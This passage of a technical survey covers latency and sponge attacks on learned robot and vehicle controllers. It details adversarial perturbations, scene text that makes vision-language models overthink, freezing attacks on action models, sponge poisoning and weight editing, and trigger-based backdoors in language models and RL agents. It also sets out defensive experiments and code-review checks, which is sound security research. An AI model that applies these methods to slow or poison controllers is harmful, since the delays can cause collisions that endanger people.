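subject to ‖δₜ‖∞ ≤ ε and ‖π(oₜ + δₜ) − π(oₜ)‖ ≤ η.

Here C is the time the target hardware takes to compute the action, π is the policy, and ‖δₜ‖∞ is the largest change to any number in the observation. The tolerance η allows a tiny change in a continuous action, such as a steering angle. If the policy chooses from a list of actions, its choice must stay the same. If it picks actions at random, the attacker should preserve the probabilities of each action, because two random picks can differ even without an attack.

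An attacker can't calculate a useful gradient of the running time. On a zero-skipping chip, a white-box attacker could use a smooth estimate D of the activation density instead, and maximise

D(oₜ + δₜ) − c‖π(oₜ + δₜ) − π(oₜ)‖²,

where a larger c gives more weight to preserving the action. A black-box attacker would have to measure running time for many versions of the same observation. This is difficult on a moving vehicle, because the scene changes between attempts, but easier with a copy of the controller on a bench.

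Extra running time makes an action late only when it exceeds the slack, so an attacker who wants to cause a crash should maximise missed deadlines at dangerous moments rather than average running time.

Keeping the agent's action unchanged helps a researcher separate the effect of slowness from the effect of bad decisions, but a real attacker may have no reason to keep it unchanged. An attacker who can alter the camera image could instead try to make the policy steer into a wall. A sponge attack becomes more attractive if a monitor checks the actions, if training has made the policy resistant to misleading images, or if the attacker wants to drain the battery.

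### What makes a policy hard to slow

Many policies are small. For example, a policy that receives 17 sensor readings, has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, and outputs 6 motor commands needs 17 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 6 = 71,424 multiplications. Hardware that doesn't skip zeros does all of these multiplications for every observation.

Suppose instead that the hardware skips zeros and half the hidden values are normally zero. An ordinary observation then takes 37,888 multiplications. Removing every zero would raise this to 71,424, nearly 1.9 times as many. At a billion multiplications per second, the attack would add 0.034 ms, which is negligible compared with the corridor vehicle's 20 ms of slack. Hidden layers that used tanh would have almost no zeros to remove, for the reason behind the 1/p ceiling.

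Such a policy also gives the attacker few numbers to change. An attacker who makes very small changes to the 17 readings while keeping all six motor commands constant can generally alter the readings in only 11 independent directions. Four stacked camera images of 84 by 84 pixels contain 28,224 numbers, which would leave 28,218 directions with the same six commands held constant. An attacker might influence a camera from outside the machine, but would probably need access to the machine's electronics to alter joint or gyroscope readings.

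An attacker who crafts a new change for each observation must also be fast enough to read the observation, find the change and deliver it before the policy starts processing that observation. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) concerns this problem for attacks that try to make an agent fail at its task.

A gradient step typically takes about three times as long as running the network once, because the attacker must also work backwards through the layers. On similar hardware, each step would take about 30 ms for the corridor vehicle's 10 ms network. The attacker could complete one step in a 50 ms control period, but ten steps would take about 300 ms. Withholding the camera image for that long would itself delay the controller, so the attacker would no longer need a sponge example.

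### What would make an attack easier

Policies that use images are better targets than those that use a few sensor readings, because their networks are usually larger and the attacker can spread a change over thousands of pixels. Image-based policies are even more vulnerable on a zero-skipping chip, particularly if the designer chose a short control period based on the chip's average speed.

An attacker also has many chances to slow a controller. The corridor vehicle processes 72,000 observations an hour, and consecutive camera images usually look alike. The attacker could start each search from the change found for the previous image and strengthen the attack gradually, taking one gradient step per image. This might avoid the long search, but nobody appears to have tested it for slowing a policy.

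An attacker could avoid searching during the attack altogether by preparing a universal perturbation, which is one pattern for every observation. To make one, the attacker would record N observations while the policy runs normally and choose a single δ that maximises the average

(1/N) Σᵢ C(oᵢ + δ).

Adding the finished pattern to each image takes almost no time, and Shapira and colleagues showed that this can slow an object detector. The fixed patterns that Raptis and Stratigopoulos made for spiking networks are more relevant to a policy because they increase the work inside the network itself. Gu and colleagues report that these patterns took about a minute to make, and that Raptis and Stratigopoulos present them as the first universal sponge attack of this kind on any type of network.

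Those patterns were much weaker than changes made for individual inputs, and they changed 9 to 27% of the answers. At those rates, the attack would change roughly two to five actions every second for a policy that acts 20 times a second, so any harm might come from the wrong actions rather than delay. Gu and colleagues mention that an attacker might deliver such a pattern through stuck pixels, a fixed light in the camera's view or a compromised sensor driver, but nobody has demonstrated these methods.

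If a universal pattern delays the vehicle's controller, the vehicle will drift into positions that the original recordings don't include. The attacker may then need to record new observations during the attack and improve the pattern several times.

### Comparing types of controller

None of the measurements in this table comes from a reinforcement learning policy. The last column is an inference from how each controller works.

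| Type of controller | Measured on other systems | Inferred for a learned controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small dense policy that uses sensor readings | No sponge measurement found | Almost constant running time, so a missed deadline is very unlikely |
| Image policy on an ordinary GPU | No consistent slowdown of image classifiers (Shumailov and colleagues) | A missed deadline is unlikely unless another stage varies |
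| Image policy on a zero-skipping chip | Slowdown factors of 1.12 to 1.59 for classifiers on a simulated chip (Krithivasan and colleagues) | A missed deadline is possible if the policy takes much of the period and slack is small |
| Spiking policy | 1.5 to 2.6 times as many operations in classifiers, but no measurement of running time (Raptis and Stratigopoulos) | Greater battery drain is likely, and the delay depends on the chip |
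| Policy with early exits | Nearly all images used the full classifier (DeepSloth) | Running time can rise to that of the full network |
| Policy behind a detector with non-maximum suppression | Slowdown factors of up to 2.5 on a laptop (Shapira and colleagues) | Observations can arrive late even if the policy's own speed is constant |
| Policy behind a detector and tracker | Reported average slowdown of 28.4 times for the whole camera pipeline (SlowTrack) | The most exposed type here, if the attacker can create many false tracks |
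| Learned planner with tree search | No sponge measurement found | A fixed number of simulations can cause lateness, and a fixed time limit can cause worse plans |

For most controllers, the components around the policy are therefore a more likely source of delay than the policy itself. How a policy was trained has little direct effect on the risk of delay. A steering network of a given size takes the same time on dense hardware whether it learned from rewards or from human examples. Training matters more once a delay occurs, because it affects how well the policy copes with late observations and actions.

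### An experiment that would settle the matter

A useful experiment needs a simulator that keeps running while the policy computes, and the computer that will control the real machine. The attack should run on a separate computer, because otherwise the search itself could slow the controller. Five sets of runs would separate the possible causes of a drop in performance:

| Observations | Timing | What the runs measure |
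| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | As measured live | Normal performance |
| Random noise with the same limit ε | As measured live | The effect of any disturbance of that size |
| Sponge examples | As measured live | The full attack |
| Clean | Delays recorded during the full attack | The effect of delay alone |
| Sponge examples | Delays recorded during the clean runs | The effect of changed actions alone |

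*RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing reinforcement learning under difficult conditions, shows how to inject the delays. It can give the policy an old observation, apply an old action, or hold each command for longer. It interpolates between stored observations so that a delay shorter than one step isn't rounded away. Interpolating between two camera images would produce a blend that no camera would record, so testing a policy that takes images as input requires short simulation steps and actual past images instead.

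*RobustRLlib* draws the extra length of a control period at random from an exponential distribution. The deciding experiment should use delays recorded under attack, since an attacker may cause long delays in succession or at the worst moments. Even recorded delays may not line up with the same dangerous moments when the vehicle takes a different path, so the tester should start the matched runs from the same positions and repeat them many times.

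The tester should report three results separately:

- **Return.** This is the total reward in each run, and shows whether the attack harmed performance.
- **Missed deadlines.** Gu and colleagues recommend subtracting the normal miss rate from the rate under attack, because dividing them is impossible when the normal rate is zero. They also recommend reporting the longest series of consecutive misses and the recovery time after the attack stops.
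- **Changed actions.** The tester should save each observation with and without the attack, run both versions through the policy afterwards, and compare the actions. Comparing actions from two live runs would be misleading, because the vehicle soon reaches different positions.

Suppose the average return is 100 in clean runs, 98 with random noise and 60 under the full attack. If the recorded delays alone reduce it to 62 and the sponge examples with normal timing reduce it only to 97, delay caused most of the damage. If those two results are swapped, the sponge examples did most of their damage by changing the agent's actions.

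The experiment should include several policies trained from different random starting points, since their activation densities may differ. Timing one sponge example a thousand times can't replace testing several policies because, as Gu and colleagues point out, repeated timings of one input show measurement noise but not how much the attack varies between inputs.

A sensible first step is to pause the simulator and give a white-box attacker unlimited time to search. If this attacker can't use up the slack, a similar attacker with only 50 ms per observation is unlikely to succeed. If the first attacker can, the tester should repeat the attack with the simulator running, once with new changes computed within each period and once with a universal pattern. The report should include both the time spent preparing the attack and the time spent on each observation.

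The tester should also time the policy network separately from the detector and tracker. If a flooded tracker delays an action, that shows an attacker can slow a machine controlled by reinforcement learning, but not whether an attacker can slow the policy itself. A failed attack would be evidence only about the policies, hardware and search methods tested. A small dense policy does the same number of operations on every input, which is a further reason to expect other searches to fail too.

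## Robots controlled by large vision-language models

Some robots use much larger models than the policies discussed so far. A vision-language model takes images and text and writes text. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. If either kind writes its reasoning before the robot acts, the robot has to wait for the text, so an attacker who can lengthen the text can delay the action.

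### Why writing text takes a variable amount of time

A large vision-language model's running time depends on how many tokens it generates before its end marker, and that number varies with the input. The same is true of the translation models that Shumailov and colleagues slowed. If reading the image and instructions takes time a and generating each token takes time τ, an answer of N tokens takes roughly a + Nτ.

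In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on robot-arm and driving tasks and found that writing out the reasoning took 53 to 70% of the time for each decision. They also cite tests of an architecture that made 3 to 4 decisions a second without written reasoning and 0.3 to 0.5 with it. In *VisualThink-VLA*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut the time per decision from several seconds to less than one second by passing on selected visual information instead of text.

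Many vision-language-action models write no text. OpenVLA produces seven tokens for each action, one for each direction in which the arm can move or turn and one for the gripper. Others, such as π0.5, start from random numbers and refine them into a short sequence of future actions in a fixed number of steps. These models do nearly the same amount of work for every image, and an attacker cannot make their output longer. Output length might vary more in a model that marks the end of its action sequence with a special token, so a tester should check what makes the output stop.

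A model can also learn from written reasoning without making the robot wait for it. Lu and colleagues trained a model to write reasoning but prevented the part that produces actions from reading it. This model performed as well as one that waited for the text, with up to 3.4 times lower latency. On most tasks it can skip the text entirely. On tasks where later decisions need the text as a memory, it writes the text while the robot carries out its current actions, and the latency is

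T_action + max(0, T_reason − T_exec),

where the three times are for computing the actions, writing the text and carrying out the actions. If the robot takes 1 second to carry out its actions and the text takes 0.6 seconds, the text adds no delay. An attack that tripled the writing time to 1.8 seconds would add 0.8 seconds.

### Which of these models use reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence on slowing or stopping these models comes from systems that did not learn robot control through reinforcement learning. OpenVLA, π0, and Lu and colleagues' models for robot arms all learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve how general-purpose models answer questions, but that training does not use the results of the models' driving.

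One exception is AutoVLA, a driving model whose developers improved it with reinforcement learning after its initial training. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) lists its latency as 3.95 seconds before this step and 1.31 seconds after it. Latency probably fell because the improved model writes less. An attack that made it write at length again might undo this speedup, much as an attack on early exits makes a network run all its layers.

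*When Should a Robot Think?* (2026) describes a small policy that decides at each step whether a robot should act at once or first consult a language model. The policy's reward is the task reward minus λδ, where δ is the time the step took and λ sets the size of the penalty for delay. An attacker might make easy scenes look difficult so that the policy consults the language model more often. Nobody appears to have tested this attack.

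### Slowing a driving assistant with a sign

The most direct evidence of an attack comes from Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*. They placed readable text in road scenes to make vision-language models produce unnecessarily long reasoning. The attacker could put up a sign but couldn't see the model's internals or change its instructions, which were to state a driving decision in one sentence.

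Han and colleagues generated candidate texts with a language model and kept the ones that most lengthened the answers of the model Gemma3. They then used a genetic search to recombine parts of these texts. Complete answers could take more than 80 seconds, so they scored most candidates using only the first 32 tokens of the answer. These scores ranked candidates in roughly the same order as the full running times (a rank correlation of 0.73).

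The researchers tested the four best texts on 3,000 road photographs that they had not used in the search, digitally adding the text to each photograph. They ran each combination three times, with and without the text. The printed-sign results come from a separate test with a real camera.

| Model | Average slowdown, weakest to strongest text | Added delay exceeded in 5% of cases | Slowdown with printed sign |
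| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-VL | 1.15–2.24× | 29.5 s | 4.74× |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.81–3.11× | 69.5 s | 2.06× |
| Gemma3 | 2.25–6.96× | 36.7 s | 2.03× |

The often-quoted factor of 6.96 is for Gemma3, the model used in the search. The other two models better show how the attack works on an unfamiliar target, and their largest average factor was 3.11. The delay also varied widely between images. It was slight for many answers but exceeded a minute for a few.

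Han and colleagues compared one of the four texts with simpler alternatives on 100 images:

| Model | Final text | Best text before the genetic search | Plain request to reason step by step | Unrelated text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-VL | 4.54× | 2.72× | 1.32× | 0.97× |
| Qwen3-VL | 3.52× | 2.65× | 1.36× | 1.04× |
| Gemma3 | 16.75× | 2.23× | 3.52× | 1.01× |

The unrelated text had almost no effect, so the slowdown was not due only to extra words in the image. Prompts from two earlier attacks on text-only models also had little effect on Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL when Han and colleagues placed them in the image. But the slowdown of 16.75 is not typical. On the full set of 3,000 images, no text slowed Gemma3 by more than 6.96 on average, and the text that slowed Kimi-VL by 4.54 on the 100 images slowed it by only 2.24.

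All these slowdown factors also depend on the maximum answer length, which Han and colleagues kept fixed but do not report. At least one text made Gemma3 reach that limit during the search. Gu and colleagues point out that when an attack reaches the limit, the slowdown factor mostly depends on how much longer the limit is than a normal answer. A developer who set a lower limit could therefore see a much smaller factor from the same sign.

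In the physical test, Han and colleagues printed the text on A3 paper and stood it about 1.9 metres from a camera on a small robotic vehicle in an office. They recorded latency and output length, repeating each measurement three times. The test shows that the attack can work through a real camera. Because the scene was static and the vehicle did not drive, it does not show whether the attack can cause a driving error or whether a moving camera could read the sign for long enough.

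### From tokens to metres

Han and colleagues give the timings for four answers about the same image, which are enough to estimate the time per token:

| Text in the scene | Tokens in the answer | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated text | 115 | 8.2 s |
| Plain request to reason | 177 | 12.4 s |
| Best text before the genetic search | 392 | 26.8 s |
| Final text | 714 | 47.7 s |

The final text produced 599 more tokens than the unrelated text and took 39.5 seconds longer, so each extra token took about 0.066 seconds. The two answers in between fit the same rate closely. A vehicle that keeps moving at speed v while it waits travels an extra distance of

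v × 0.066 × (extra tokens).

At 2 metres per second, the corridor vehicle would travel 79 metres in the time needed to generate 599 extra tokens. On a computer that needed only 0.005 seconds per token, the same answer would add 3 seconds, or 6 metres of travel, even though the slowdown factor would be nearly the same.

Even the shortest answer took 8.2 seconds, during which the vehicle would travel more than 16 metres. A model this slow could not steer the vehicle directly, even without an attack. A more plausible design uses the large model to choose goals and a fast controller to steer and avoid obstacles. An attack that lengthened the model's answers would then leave the vehicle following an old goal. This could be harmless in an empty corridor but dangerous if the vehicle relied on the large model to notice that the route had become unsafe.

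The delay is harder to predict when one decision requires several calls to a model. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) estimates the total as

T ≈ N(t_model + t_tool + t_net),

where N is now the number of calls, and the three times are for the model, any software tool it uses and the network. If an attack doubled both the number of calls and the time for each one, the decision would take four times as long. The paper also notes that developers rarely specify what the robot should do in the meantime, such as hold its position or continue its last command.

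### Attacks on models that output actions

An attacker can also stop a robot from acting without making it compute for longer. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) changed each pixel of a camera image by at most 4 of 255 levels so that a vision-language-action model produced an end marker or a command to do nothing. To make the images work with many instructions, they repeatedly reworded a set of 20 instructions to make freezing harder, then adjusted the image so that the model froze despite the new wording.

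The altered images froze OpenVLA in 95.4% of cases, SpatialVLA in 73.3% and π0 in 59.8%, an average of 76.2%. Random noise of the same size froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and never froze the other two. The attack is white-box, and Wang and colleagues evaluated it only on simulated tasks.

They did not measure running time. An early end marker shortens the output, so a frozen model may do less computation than usual. Gu and colleagues therefore classify the attack as denial of action. A monitor that checks only for missed deadlines would not detect it, because the command to do nothing can arrive on time.

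No published attack appears to have measured added computation in a model that outputs robot actions. *ReasonBreak* (May 2026) described the reasoning of such models as a largely unexplored target and noted that most slowdown attacks had been on text-only models. In a September 2026 survey, Gu and colleagues found only one attack on a vehicle or robot model of this general kind that met their definition of a latency attack, and it targeted a driving model that answers questions in text. *ChronoPatch* (November 2026) cites the work by Han and colleagues as its example of a slowdown attack on robotic models.

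The attack that Gu and colleagues counted is from Liu, Wang and colleagues' *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025). They tampered with 10% of the training images so that a faint reflection would make the model begin its answer with irrelevant text. In one test, the average answer grew about 30%, from 176.7 to 228.8 words. They call this a latency effect but report words, not seconds, and they did not connect the model to a moving vehicle.

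Attacks on video models may be a next step towards attacks on robots. Gu and colleagues report that the VidDoS attack increased the latency of three video models more than 15-fold with one prepared image patch, a form of universal perturbation. These models produce text, so the result does not apply to a model that outputs a fixed number of action values.

### How delay affects success and collisions

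Tests without an attacker show how much harm delay can do to robots controlled by large models. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RT-Safe*, had eight vision-language models guide a robot through a simulated city with pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signals. They compared a simulator that paused while the model chose an action with one that kept running. These are the results in the most crowded setting:

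| Measure | Simulator pauses | Simulator keeps running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without any safety incident | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |

When the simulator kept running, about 84% of collisions happened while the robot was waiting for the model's decision. Stopping until the answer arrives is therefore not always safe. The comparison between simulators does not completely isolate the effect of delay, because Xu and colleagues also told the models which kind of simulator they were in, and the models chose shorter moves in the one that kept running.

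Xu and colleagues then let the models reason for longer. Collisions while the robot was acting fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but collisions while it waited rose from 34.3 to 56.1. The extra reasoning slightly improved the actions but left the robot exposed to collisions for longer while it waited. Extra text that an attacker provokes would probably improve the actions less, or not at all.

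They also used reinforcement learning to train a policy built on a smaller vision-language model. It had 2.0 collisions per 100 metres, compared with 6.7 for a policy that imitated an expert and 17.8 for the same model without this training. All three had a fixed delay of 3 seconds. The result suggests that training can help a robot cope with a constant delay, but the experiment did not test a delay that an attacker varies.

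Much shorter delays can matter for robot arms. *VLALagBench* includes tasks with objects that move at 0.1 metres per second, or 1 centimetre in 100 ms. Adding 100 ms of latency reduced the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. Acting on old observations harms performance on tasks that require precise positioning, while pauses harm it on tasks that require continuous movement.

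A robot can avoid pauses by carrying out actions planned earlier while the model computes new ones, but only until those actions run out. Suppose the model plans 10 actions of 50 ms each and starts each computation as soon as the last one finishes. If a computation takes as long as L actions, the first L actions of the new plan are out of date when it arrives, and the robot needs the next L to keep moving during the following computation. The 10 actions must therefore cover 2L, so a computation can take up to 250 ms. A delay of tens of seconds, like the longest ones that Han and colleagues caused, would use up the whole plan.

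Nobody appears to have tested text like that of Han and colleagues on a robot that has to keep acting while the model writes. The simulator in *RT-Safe* could support such a test, because it already counts the model's response time. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) describes another suitable simulator, with 18 robot-arm tasks that continue while the model computes. The test could use the design proposed for learned policies in the previous section, with unrelated text in place of random noise.

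## Checking the training code and the delivered weights

Most of the attacks described so far reach a controller through its sensors. In sponge poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with training so that ordinary camera images take more computation once the vehicle is in use. This could happen if a developer pays another company to train a network, or if several parties train it together and one is hostile. An attacker might also edit the trained network before the developer installs it.

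### How the altered training works

Training normally adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss L, which measures how wrong its answers are. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, introduced an attack that makes the training code minimise

L − λE

instead. E is a smooth count of the network's non-zero activations, and λ sets how much the count matters. The way to make this total small is to keep L low and E high, so the network learns to give correct answers with few zeros. A chip that saves time by skipping zeros then has less to skip.

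An exact count can't guide training. It stays the same when an activation moves from 0.1 to 0.2, so it gives the training algorithm no direction to follow. Cinà and colleagues therefore replaced it with a sum in which each activation φ contributes

φ²/(φ² + σ),

where σ is a small positive constant. With σ = 0.0001, the count for three activations works out as follows:

| Activation φ | φ² | Contribution |
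| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 / 0.0001 = 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.0101 ≈ 0.990 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 / 4.0001 ≈ 1.000 |
| Total | | about 1.99 (the exact count is 2) |

The original sponge search instead rewards a large norm, which can grow without making more activations non-zero. A large norm also conflicts with weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small. When Cinà and colleagues used the norm in training, it never raised energy use by more than 1%, and in one case the network's accuracy fell from 77% to 19%.

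An activation equal to √σ, or 0.01 in this example, counts as one half. If σ is too large, many small activations hardly count, but if it is too small, the curve is almost flat except very close to zero, and the training algorithm again has little gradient to follow. Cinà and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 10⁻¹⁰ and got their best results between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶.

The attacker needs to alter only some training steps. The code checks whether the current training example is on the attacker's list and uses the altered loss only if it is. Cinà and colleagues altered 5% or 15% of the updates and found little difference between the two, while the value of λ mattered much more.

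### Accuracy and energy

Cinà and colleagues tested two image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger VGG16, on photographs of objects (CIFAR10), German road signs (GTSRB) and faces (CelebA). The table shows their results with 15% of updates altered and the larger values of λ. The last column is the most the attack could achieve, calculated from how much energy zero-skipping saves on the clean network.

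| Data and network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Energy, poisoned / clean | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects, ResNet-18 | 92.3% | 90.9% | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| Objects, VGG16 | 88.0% | 87.9% | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| Road signs, ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 92.9% | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| Road signs, VGG16 | 93.3% | 93.2% | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Faces, ResNet-18 | 76.2% | 78.1% | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| Faces, VGG16 | 77.1% | 79.7% | 1.57 | 1.59 |

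The attack came much closer to its upper limit than the sponge examples for image networks did. A developer who checked only accuracy would have little reason to suspect it. The networks trained on faces even became more accurate, perhaps because using more neurons helped them learn.

All the energy figures come from the chip simulator that Shumailov and colleagues built for the original sponge examples. Cinà and colleagues did not measure running time. If time rose by the same factor as energy, the strongest result would lengthen the corridor vehicle's 10 ms policy computation to 15.7 ms. If poisoning also slowed the detection stage by that factor, the action would be ready after about 46 ms, 4 ms before the deadline. With so little slack, a much weaker attack through the camera could make the vehicle miss the deadline.

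The attack mainly affects ReLU and max pooling, a step that keeps the largest value in each small region. Convolutions rarely output an exact zero, so the attack has few zeros to remove. The same is true of policies that use tanh.

### Measurements on phones

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, put poisoned networks on two real phone processors. They trained two small image networks on CIFAR10, altered a quarter of the updates, and ran each network continuously until it had used a measurable amount of battery. The running times below exclude the start of each test, because the phones slowed down as they heated up. The ranges cover three values of λ.

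| Processor and network | Battery used, clean | Battery used, poisoned | Change in running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV3 | 16% | 17–21% | −9% to −13% |
| Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV2 | 16% | 20% | +0.4% |
| Snapdragon 845, MobileNetV3 | 16% | 18–19% | −0.3% to −2% |
| Snapdragon 845, MobileNetV2 | 14% | 16% | +4.5% |

The poisoned networks used more battery, but they did not run consistently slower. On the newer processor, the poisoned MobileNetV3 finished sooner than the clean one. The battery result is also uncertain, because multiplying the power that Wang and colleagues recorded on that processor by the running time shows total energy changing by only −4% to +2%, which doesn't match the fall in battery level.

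There is some evidence that sponge poisoning slows cheaper phones. *The SkipSponge attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2025) reports that Paul and Kourtellis found an average increase in running time of 13% on low-end devices. The same increase would add 1.3 ms to the running time of the corridor vehicle's policy.

Extra energy use could also cause delay indirectly. Processors reduce their speed when they get too hot, so a poisoned network might pass a short test but slow down after half an hour of driving.

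### Editing finished weights

SkipSponge, the attack te Lintelo and colleagues developed, needs no access to training. It changes a network's biases, the constants the network adds to its internal values. Raising a bias makes more of the values that reach the next ReLU step positive, so fewer become zero.

Suppose the values entering one ReLU unit are normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. About 16% are positive. Raising the bias by 0.5 makes 31% positive, and raising it by 1 makes half of them positive. The attack applies this idea as follows:

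1. Find the ReLU steps and the layers just before them.
2. Run a few examples through the network and record the values that each bias affects.
3. In the first of these layers, pick the bias whose values have the lowest mean.
4. Raise it by half a standard deviation, then measure accuracy and simulated energy.
5. Keep raising it, up to two standard deviations in total. If accuracy has fallen too far or energy use has dropped, undo the last change.
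6. Repeat with the other biases, then move on to the next layer.

The attack needs little data. On CIFAR-10, it raised VGG-16's energy use by 3.3% with only five images, compared with 4.0% when it used 1% of the training set. Most of the increase came from the first few layers, which have the most activations.

When allowed to reduce accuracy by up to 5 percentage points, SkipSponge raised simulated energy use by 1.4 to 13.1% across all the networks tested. The largest increase was for an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. On image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, SkipSponge added 3 to 4%, while sponge poisoning added 23 to 33%. Te Lintelo and colleagues did not measure latency. Even if running time rose by the full 13.1%, the corridor vehicle's policy would take only 1.3 ms longer.

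An attacker who can alter a detector's weights may be able to do much more. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that flipped 31 bits in a detector's stored parameters and increased latency by up to 71.6 ms, a factor of 20.4, by affecting non-maximum suppression. That would make the corridor vehicle late by a wide margin. The attacker flipped the bits with a hardware fault, which requires either running a program on the victim's computer or having physical access to it.

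### Slowdowns that wait for a trigger

Ordinary sponge poisoning slows the network on every input, so a developer who times the delivered model on the vehicle's computer will measure its true speed and can allow for it. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays inactive until a particular pattern, called a trigger, appears in the input.

Gu and colleagues describe an energy backdoor by Brachemi Meftah and others that works this way. On hardware that skips zeros, the poisoned image networks use more energy when the trigger is present and perform normally on clean images. Another attack poisons an object detector so that images with the trigger take longer in non-maximum suppression. The detector attack is more dangerous for a controller, because the added suppression time can far exceed the time that skipping zeros saves.

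The same survey covers poisoning of early-exit networks, which prevents early exits and increases the computation in each layer. In one attack on a language model, poisoning less than 1% of the training data made the model write without stopping whenever the trigger appeared, and the effect survived later safety training. Such an attack could delay a robot that waits for written reasoning before it acts.

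### Slower models and slower training

Sponge poisoning is meant to slow the finished model, but the altered code may also add some time to training.

Cinà and colleagues use a formula to compare the computation needed for training, and give no measured times in their main results. Their algorithm processes each altered example twice, once for L and once for E. If this doubles the time for those examples, altering 5% of the training examples makes training about 5% longer, and altering 15% makes it about 15% longer. Total training time still grows in the same way with the amount of data and the size of the network. A developer could easily mistake a 5% increase for ordinary variation between runs.

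Other attacks do target training time. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that changes only the order in which a network receives its training data. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the order affects the result. The attacker trains a second network alongside the first, uses it to estimate how difficult each example is, and feeds the examples to the first network in a harmful order, such as from easiest to hardest.

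They found that training for one epoch, or one pass through the data, in an order chosen by the attacker could slow learning or undo all progress so far. In one set of tests, they rearranged the examples within and across the small batches used for each training step. The best test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 91% to between 26 and 31%. Those scores came from the first epoch, while the attacker was still collecting data, and accuracy in later epochs was close to random guessing. The finished network performs the same number of operations as it would without the attack, so a vehicle using it would steer badly, but its steering commands would not be delayed.

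#### How a slower policy can lengthen training

In reinforcement learning, a slower model can directly lengthen training, because the agent must run its policy to collect training data. The following figures are a calculation, not a measurement. Suppose each round of training collects 2,048 steps, and each step takes 1 ms to simulate and 0.2 ms to run the policy. An update of the weights then takes 1 second. The round takes

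2,048 × (1 + 0.2) ms + 1,000 ms ≈ 3.46 s.

If the policy becomes 1.4 times as slow, it takes 0.28 ms per step, and the round takes about 3.62 seconds, which is 4.7% longer. Training for a million steps would take about 29.5 minutes instead of 28.1.

The increase is small because the policy takes up only 12% of the round. If the simulator took only 0.1 ms per step, the same slowdown would lengthen the round by about 10%. If the weight update also took 1.4 times as long, the original round would take about 16% longer.

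A poisoned policy's slowdown may not appear on the training computer. Developers often train on ordinary GPUs, which generally don't skip scattered zeros, and then install the policy on different hardware. The policy could collect data at full speed during training and run slowly only on a vehicle whose chip skips zeros, so normal training logs are not evidence that the finished policy is fast.

### Sponge poisoning of a reinforcement learning policy

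One search of arXiv in early December 2026 found no published case of sponge poisoning against a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Gu and colleagues' survey lists attacks delivered through training data, training code and weights, but none targets such a policy.

The attack would be fairly simple to adapt. An attacker could subtract λE from the loss used to train the policy, and calculate E from the policy's activations on the observations just collected. Many algorithms also train a second network to estimate future reward, but the attacker would leave it out of E because the vehicle doesn't use it after training. The attacker would also have to check that the agent still earned a normal reward, since the developer is likely to test that.

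*Execute Order 66* (2022), a study of data poisoning in reinforcement learning, notes that many algorithms discard old data as the policy changes. An attacker who can only supply data must therefore keep producing new poisoned data for the current policy. Altered training code avoids this problem because it runs at every update.

Research on backdoors shows that an attacker can gain considerable control over an agent through training. *TrojDRL* (2019) and *SleeperNets* (2024) made agents behave normally until a trigger appeared in the observation, then take actions that served the attacker. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) hid a backdoor in one component of the training software, where it survived full retraining of the model. These attacks are evidence that training access is dangerous, but they don't show that a poisoned policy would miss its deadlines, because they change the agent's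 actions rather than its computation time.

Sponge attacks can add only a little delay to many policies. In the earlier example of a small policy with two hidden layers of 256 units, removing every zero added only 0.034 ms. A large image policy on a chip that skips zeros is a more plausible target.

### Reviewing the code and tracing the weights

A reviewer can start with the part of the training code that calculates the loss. Sponge poisoning needs the activations of many layers, so code that records them and uses them in the loss needs an explanation. Some developers legitimately penalize activations to create more zeros. They add λE to the loss, which reduces the number of non-zero activations, whereas sponge poisoning subtracts it to increase the number. The reviewer should also look for conditions that apply a different loss to some examples, because the attack may affect only one update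 in 20.

The review should cover the libraries and settings used for the run as well as the main training script. In their work on data ordering, Shumailov and colleagues point out that an attacker could place code in the operating system, the disk, the storage system, or the software that samples or loads the data. The developer should also install the libraries from a trusted source.

In a SkipSponge attack, the attacker edits the weights after training, so the training code shows no trace of it. To make such changes detectable, the training system can calculate a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and sign the hash. The vehicle's developer then checks the signature and the hash before installation. These checks show that the file hasn't changed since training, but they can't rule out an attack during training.

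### Comparing the delivered model with a clean one

The most direct test is to train clean models with the same design and compare them with the delivered one. Ideally, the developer trains several from different random starting points, since clean models also differ from one another. A policy affects which observations it sees, so every model should be tested on the same recorded observations. If five clean policies have activation densities between 0.48 and 0.53 and the delivered policy's is 0.71, something is probably wrong.

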